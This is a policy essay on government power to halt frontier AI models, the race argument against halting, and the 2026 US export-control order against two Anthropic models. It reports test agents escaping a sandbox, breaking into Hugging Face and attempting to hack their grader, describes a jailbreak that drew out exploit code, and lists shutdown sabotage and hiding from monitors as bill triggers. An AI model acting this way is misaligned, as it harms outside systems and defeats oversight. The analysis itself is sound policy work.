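# Halting a dangerous AI model when rival states keep developing

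## The argument that stopping alone is pointless

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop releasing, using or training a particular AI model. Governments are gaining or seeking the power to issue these orders against frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability any developer has reached. The case for this power is the same as for other dangerous products. If tests show that a product is unsafe, an official keeps it out of use until the maker fixes it.

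The most common objection to halting a dangerous AI model is the race argument, which claims that halting at home is useless or harmful because rivals will continue. The United States and China dominate frontier AI, and neither government can give orders to the other's companies. On this view, if the United States stops a model and China does not, China will have the same capability a little later, and the United States will have given up time for nothing. The argument is directed at a unilateral pause, which is a stop or delay by one state or company without a matching commitment from its rivals. A multilateral pause, which several states undertake together, has different problems.

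### The events of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. The company later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own models, so it is hard to blame the episode on one careless firm.

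In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, emphasized that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The episode hurt no one and cost little. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

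In his 12 September essay, he asked companies and governments to slow the rate at which models improve. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said the same day that they shared his concerns. On 23 September the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council they were willing to slow down, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

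President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown for several reasons, only one of which is the race argument. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him on most of them. He told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. He posted that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His race argument was that the United States leads China and must keep leading, because "whoever wins AI, wins". At the UN on 22 September, he added an economic reason, saying he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

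Only the claim about winning against China gives a president a reason to let a model go ahead because of what a foreign rival might do, even after a test has shown the model to be dangerous. The other objections to a halt don't depend on China. If the warnings are exaggerated, there is no dangerous model to halt. If the government already has the power it needs, the dispute is over when to use it. The economic objection concerns what a halt would cost at home.

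Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, used that claim to oppose any moratorium, saying that "China will overlap us". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the company heads should slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The two positions do not fit together very well, because stopping shortens a country's lead by the same amount whether its developers stop by choice or under orders. That lead is the number of months a rival needs to reach the developers' current capability.

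### Where a government can stop a model, and who gives the order

The earliest point to stop a model is before training begins. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a dataset and acquires its basic abilities, is the longest and most expensive stage of development, and stopping before it prevents the capability from ever existing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards first. Smaller internal research continued during the delay, which makes up for some of the lost time.

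A government could also order a halt during training. By then the model exists as its weights, the numbers learned so far, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. The order would stop the training but would not delete the weights.

The next stage is internal use, when the developer uses the finished model inside the company. Outsiders tend to overlook this stage, though OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. This is also when a model can help build its successor. Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days during which a much more capable new model could do safety work but not help develop the next frontier models.

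Public release is the last and most visible point. Releasing an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, is also irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

The stage at which a country halts a model affects both how much the country gives up and what harm it prevents. An order that blocks only the release lets the developer keep improving the model in private, so the country gives up little of its lead. But the order doesn't reduce the dangers inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the break-in.

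Finding a danger and ordering a stop are separate jobs. An auditor is a government body or licensed outside organisation that tests a model or inspects its developer and reports what it finds. The "embedded evaluators" that Amodei wants inside every frontier company are auditors in this sense. They would work there much as bank supervisors work inside banks, with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents, but they could not switch anything off.

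By June 2026, Amodei was asking for mandatory tests and for a government able to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His second essay on pacing, dated 30 November, separates testing from blocking. According to the summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could then block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

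An auditor's report does not shorten anyone's lead in AI. The race argument starts to matter when officials have to decide how to act on the report, and they are in a poor position to ignore that argument. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) explains that companies know most about their systems but have a commercial interest in how governments regulate them, while governments can demand accountability but want national leadership in AI, which pushes them to move quickly.

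### The race argument in five steps

People usually state the argument in a sentence. Written out, it has five premises.

1. A halt binds only the developers within the reach of the state that orders it.
2. The rival continues.
3. The rival soon reaches the same capability.
4. The danger therefore arrives anyway.
5. The state that stopped has meanwhile lost power to its rival.

Premise 1 is close to a plain fact of law, except that a state can slow down developers it has no authority over if they depend on its goods. Export controls (legal limits on supplying goods, software or technology to foreigners) on advanced chips work this way.

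Premises 2 and 3 are predictions. A ChinaTalk article argues that Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did, contrary to the common intuition that China would continue at about its present rate until it took the lead. Chinese developers get part of their speed from following American ones. They train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and they buy training material cheaply a few months after the leaders have paid full price for it.

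Premise 3 depends almost entirely on what "soon" means. Most estimates put Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier, which is longer than a six-week halt but much shorter than a three-year one. Officials can't act on the premise unless whoever asserts it gives a number of months.

Premise 4 is the weakest step because it assumes that a rival model with the same capabilities would be just as dangerous. This is true of some dangers. A model able to help design a biological weapon is dangerous whoever trained it, unless safeguards prevent it from helping. But the Hugging Face incident also involved misalignment, the agents' tendency to pursue ends their developer did not intend, which Amodei himself separates from their capabilities. A rival could match the capabilities without reproducing that fault. Its model might be worse, and ChinaTalk reports evidence that Chinese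 developers tend to rush their models out. But its faults would be a new risk, which would have arisen whether or not the first model had been stopped.

Premise 4 also leaves out the delay that stopping would cause, even if the danger arrives anyway. Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of work on existing models could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, the delay would give people time to build better defences, but it doesn't weaken premise 4 if nobody uses the time for safety work.

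People often take premise 5 for granted. It holds that falling behind on the best model makes a state weaker. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities it would lose its lead on, by how much, and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage on a frontier model would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics count as well. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage lies in compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. He credits the United States with about nine times as much compute as China, and a slower pace would not give that up. Neither writer shows that losing the lead would be harmless, but they do show that the premise needs an argument beyond the slogan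 about winning.

### Useless, harmful or never used

Three different conclusions get drawn from these premises, often in the same breath.

One conclusion is that a power to halt is useless. This follows from premises 1 to 4 and doesn't depend on any claim about the relative power of states. To answer it, a defender of halt orders has to name a harm that an order would prevent even if the rival keeps developing.

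Another version of the argument is that a halt does more harm than good. This version relies on premise 5 and does not need premise 4, because a halt might make the world somewhat safer and still harm the country more than the added safety is worth. Pointing to the accidents a halt would prevent is not enough to answer it, because those benefits have to be weighed against the harm.

The remaining conclusion, that the power will never be used, is a prediction about officials. It can be correct even if every premise is false, as long as the people who would sign the order believe the premises. Trump's position in September is decent evidence for it, since he claimed ample power over the companies and dismissed calls to slow them down in the same post. A better estimate of China's progress would do little to get the power used unless it changed the mind of the person who would sign the order.

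### One model, one country, the whole world

How hard the race argument bites depends on what is to stop.

The narrowest case is an order to halt one defective model, much as an aviation authority grounds one type of aircraft. The developer fixes the fault and resumes while its domestic competitors keep working. A country's lead depends on its best developer, so a country with several companies near the front loses little or nothing, and premise 5 hardly applies. However, similar failures have occurred across the industry, which is why Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If auditors found the same fault in every leading model, a consistent regulator would have to stop them all, which would amount to a national pause.

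The race argument is strongest against slowing all frontier development in one country, as supporters of a slowdown concede. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei grants that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead, with serious consequences for national security. On this view, a country can use its lead to work on safety until the lead runs out.

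A worldwide stop removes premises 1 and 2 for as long as everyone complies, leaving only the fear of cheating. Amodei thinks a broad agreement to limit the rate of development is much harder to reach than narrower ones, because the incentive to break it could be enormous.

The people in the dispute divide along these lines, though they do not always say which kind of halt they mean. Trump rejects a slowdown and prioritizes the lead over China. Amodei wants to slow down while keeping the lead, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause by law. His bill would suspend work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times,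 2026). Critics of any pause, such as Johnson, think even a temporary one lets China win the race.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts much of the race argument but still favors a pause. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so safety probably requires a deal with China. He would have the United States pause first, to buy time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would have it resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

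## How a government orders a model stopped

A finding of danger leads to a halt only if someone with legal authority decides that the danger is serious enough, specifies what must stop, and can punish a developer that refuses. The developer also needs a way to contest the order and to find out what would get it lifted. So far, one case has gone through nearly all of these stages. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both from its customers the same day.

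### From a jailbreak to an order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, set off the order by finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The process therefore began with a private company's test report rather than a government audit or an attack.

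Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

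Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, quotes the main demand. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

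On paper this was a licensing requirement, and Anthropic was free to apply. In practice it worked as a halt order on release.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a user in Toronto, a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, and foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff.

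Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company shut out everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build the models into their own software, where a foreign employee may use them indirectly. Checking the people who log in to Anthropic's own site would therefore not have been enough. A developer that already verified its users could have obeyed the same order and kept its American customers.

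American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, which left allies worse off. The European cybersecurity agency ENISA was invited to join the trusted group but then learned it would get no access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that when Washington restricts its best models, other countries have a strong incentive to build their own. If so, halting models through export law could gradually increase the number of rivals the United States has to worry about.

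### What kept running

The order named two models. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

The order did not stop training either. The licence requirement in Lutnick's letter covers exports and transfers, and nothing in the passage Bloomberg quoted restricts what Anthropic may train. American employees could keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside the company, but foreign employees could not, and this was the only way the order could have slowed development. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) warned that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

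Some outside users also seem to have kept access. The Next Web reported that early users of Mythos, organisations doing defensive security work, still had it after the order. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that it was removing Mythos 5 for all users, unless these organisations were using Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had given to selected partners in April.

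The order stopped little more than the model's release, and for only two and a half weeks, so it probably reduced the United States' lead very little.

### What the government knew

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened before the letter. David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case on social media. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had identified the jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks calling the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". On this account, the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

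A source close to Anthropic disputed the government's account, telling Fox Business that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But another source, familiar with the calls, said Anthropic had dismissed the government's first concerns. Neither source is named, and nobody has published a record of the calls.

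Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic also thinks no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry.

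Anthropic then tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon technique's results. It reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If these tests are right, the order withheld an ability that anyone could already get from a Chinese model outside Lutnick's authority. That would be the strongest form of premise 4 of the race argument, because the danger already existed elsewhere.

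The company ran these tests on its own product and had good reason to want this result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The government has not published a competing analysis.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That account makes it seem unlikely that CAISI recommended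 the order, although it is Anthropic's paraphrase of what CAISI concluded, and a model with strong safeguards may still be too dangerous to release.

A threshold was missing, and four House members from both parties asked for one in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence and criteria the department had used, whether it had tested every developer's models against the same standard, and whether other models on the market had the same capability.

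### Legal authority and appeal

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the Anthropic case the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

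The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports at risk of reaching military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for that concern, but they find no precedent for extending the regulation to every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

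The larger doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it at all. Rozenshtein argues that the model's weights would be the easiest thing to control under export law, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, and a user receives only the model's replies. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power.

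Commerce could answer that a rival might in time obtain the technology itself through distillation, by training on enough of the model's replies. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against this by comparison with ordinary software. People can, with difficulty, reverse engineer the machine-readable version of a program to recover its source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

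No court settled the question before the order ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated. A government with weak legal footing can evidently stop a release for a few weeks if the developer would rather negotiate than contest the order.

### How the models came back

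Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice" and did not list conditions for ending the controls, so Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to work them out in private. Anthropic's technical staff met department officials on 15 June. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, Lutnick withdrew them for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

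The fault was fixed in under three weeks with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often, and these go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June also lists three promises by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement also offers the government early access to important new models, staff to help test them, and compute for joint research. Commerce kept the right to bring back the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that the letter does not define what counts as a change in circumstances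 or a broken commitment, and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

A scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which came out of the episode, may eventually supply the missing threshold. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much skill is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure. An official using such a scale could still have ordered a halt, but would have had to explain why that score didn't matter.

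### Powers in Europe and the states

The European Union has the clearest standing power to withdraw a model. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

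The independent experts are auditors who report to the Commission, which decides whether to act because they cannot stop a model themselves. The Commission can also accept binding commitments from a developer instead of issuing an order. Lutnick did much the same, but the Commission's procedure is written down in advance.

The European power has two limits. It applies only to the European market, so a recall would leave an American developer free to sell the model everywhere else. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could get Fable 5 off the market in Europe but could not order Anthropic to stop training the next model.

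American state laws are weaker. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety plans and incident reports, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines for noncompliance. Neither state lets an auditor or official hold back a model because a test found it dangerous. A developer could report an alarming result in full and still release the model, as long as it followed its own published framework.

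### Voluntary rules with a threat behind them

Compliance with federal policy is officially voluntary. Ten days before the Anthropic order, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of deciding which models are capable enough to be covered.

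The June directive gave developers a stronger reason to follow the voluntary route. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI had already limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. The company went along with such reviews but complained that they were not sustainable.

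Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has claimed that the government already has enough tools. In practice, that looks roughly right for stopping the release of an American model at short notice, whatever a court might eventually say about the law. His claim is much less convincing for training and internal use, because export law applies only if a foreigner gets access. A team made up only of Americans could train a dangerous model and use it in-house without exporting anything.

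The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, does not fill that gap. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei welcomed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for recommending steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so an auditor who found a dangerous model could tell the company's board but would depend on the company to act.

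### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, one of the four members who questioned Lutnick in June, drafted a bill in July that would write a shutdown power into statute. His *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers few companies. It applies only to developers and operators that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to outside customers, and only to systems that took more than $100 million of compute to develop, at market prices. Officials would update these definitions every year.

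Companies covered by the definition would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Officials would also have to consider requiring milder steps for when there is credible evidence of a coming incident, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or switching customers to an earlier version. These requirements address the problem Anthropic had in June, when it could obey an order about some users only by cutting off all of them.

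The Secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
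- a model escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal its developer did not intend in a high-stakes setting

None of these count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". If an auditor found in a controlled test that a model resisted being switched off, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order on that basis. The exclusion is sensible in that developers would be reluctant to run tough tests if a bad result could shut them down. But it limits the power in Lieu's bill to responding to accidents, while the case for halt orders in this dispute is mostly about acting on test results before an accident.

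The bill does not clearly cover either of 2026's best-known cases. In the Fable 5 jailbreak, people got round safeguards, but there was no sign that the model had deceived anyone or escaped control, so the bill would not have authorised the June directive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a goal nobody had given them, but they were in a test at the time. Lawyers could dispute whether an attack on a real company still counts as part of a structured test once the agents have escaped from it.

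The bill contains little about training. Its listed shutdown powers cover running a model and giving people access to it, and its revenue rule depends on outside customers. A company that kept its most capable model entirely to itself might well escape an order about that model.

The procedure is much more detailed than anything Anthropic had in June. After an order, the company must preserve the model weights, notify users and confirm that it has complied, and officials must verify its compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

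The bill would set fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If a company defied an order for as long as the June halt lasted, the larger fine would total at most $360 million. That is a lot for most firms, but perhaps bearable for a company that investors had valued at more than $900 billion. The bill also has no test for when an order should end, and the lack of one was among the main complaints about Lutnick's letter.

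### A ban by statute

Under the bills from Senator Bernie Sanders (S. 5493) and Representative Greg Casar (H.R. 10538), Congress itself would impose the suspension and the ban, so no official would first have to find a fault in a particular model. This would avoid the arguments about evidence that dominated the Anthropic case. The bills would also cover training, which the June directive did not.

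The race argument also applies directly to it, because every American developer would have to wait until the rules were written, and the United States could lose its whole lead in that time.

Congress had not enacted any of these bills by the end of November. Casar was still campaigning for his on November 30, when he responded to Amodei's new essay by writing that "Laws are better" than blog posts (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

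### Amodei's five principles

That essay sets out what Amodei wants in a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a full account of its five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
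2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test and audit the models. If the risk is unacceptable, officials can block a release, a training run or internal use, following a clear procedure.
3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators, as he had proposed in September.
4. The wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successor becomes law, and the responsible agency can extend it.
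5. Once a model reaches a given level of capability, it must meet safety and security standards to match. If it doesn't, officials can block its training or deployment.

Amodei's proposed blocking power has broadened since June. The earlier version covered only deployment, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes him limiting it to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. By November he wanted officials to be able to stop training and internal use too. This closes the largest gap in the June directive, the European law and Lieu's bill.

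A waiting period is a short, automatic halt to one use of a model, which gives people time to study the model. It takes effect even if no one has found the model dangerous. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety work.

Amodei's fifth principle could produce the longest halts, because a developer that couldn't meet the standard would have to stay stopped until it could. How often that happened would depend on where officials set the levels and how hard the standards were to meet, and his outline specifies neither.

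In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the testing and reporting requirements but doubts that they are strong enough, because a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that tells officials little. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework for California's law and following another. He also thinks developers have already given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The power to block a model addresses some of these problems, but officials can use it well only if the reports they get are honest.

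### Incumbents and officials

Many people in the industry suspect that rules like these mainly help the companies that ask for them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, arguing that rules for frontier developers with large legal teams let incumbents set the terms and then shut out competitors. Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to do the same.

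The usual reply is that the rules apply only to the largest developers. Under Lieu's bill, a startup with $50 million in revenue would have no duties. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed every rule. An incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points. In June, Anthropic, itself an incumbent, lost its best products while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

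This doesn't fully answer Le Pogam, because a startup that grows large enough will face rules that its older competitors helped to write. For example, if the government adopted the jailbreak scale as the threshold for halting a model, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have drafted the test for when their rivals must stop. The government can use their expertise, but it should set the threshold itself and apply it to all of them.

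Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could order a model stopped. This is a little unfair, since Amodei's June essay asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the Anthropic case shows why the worry is serious. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected, and he may be right, but outsiders cannot check without a published standard.

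Officials can already stop models without a new law. Lutnick stopped two with a private letter, and Kessler has told other companies to expect the same if they don't cooperate. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress needs to set standards and a process. A statute could make abuse harder by requiring officials to publish their evidence, treat similar models alike and state what would end the order. Lieu's bill does some of this by requiring a report to Congress and giving the company access to a court. But a hostile Secretary willing to declare an incident could still keep a model offline for weeks before any judge ruled.

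## How large the lead is and how long a halt it allows

Premise 3 of the race argument is that the rival soon reaches the same capability. Testing it requires an estimate of the lead in months. Several organisations have measured the American lead over China, and most of their figures fall between four and eight months.

### The estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has the longest record of the gap. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that, by that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

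Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The strongest open-weight models in its data are Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to China's position. In May 2026, Epoch put the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January at four months.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April and found a longer gap, of about eight months (CAISI 2026). Its method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and DeepSeek's model came out close to GPT-5,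 which OpenAI had released the previous August.

In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model roughly matched an American model from December in overall capability and one from February in cyber skills, a gap of six months overall and four in cyber.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests cyber skills. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed an estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the gap may have stopped shrinking.

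Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He gave no method, but he can see Anthropic's unreleased models, which outside testers usually can't. "Rarely more than" makes his range closer to a ceiling than an average. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the lead at three to 12 months in a report that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

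### Why the estimates differ

The measured lead depends heavily on who picks the tests. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro matching American models that were two months old, while CAISI's showed it eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%.

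Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and the questions can leak into its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that these benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance, which would make the gap look larger. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's model on its own cloud servers.

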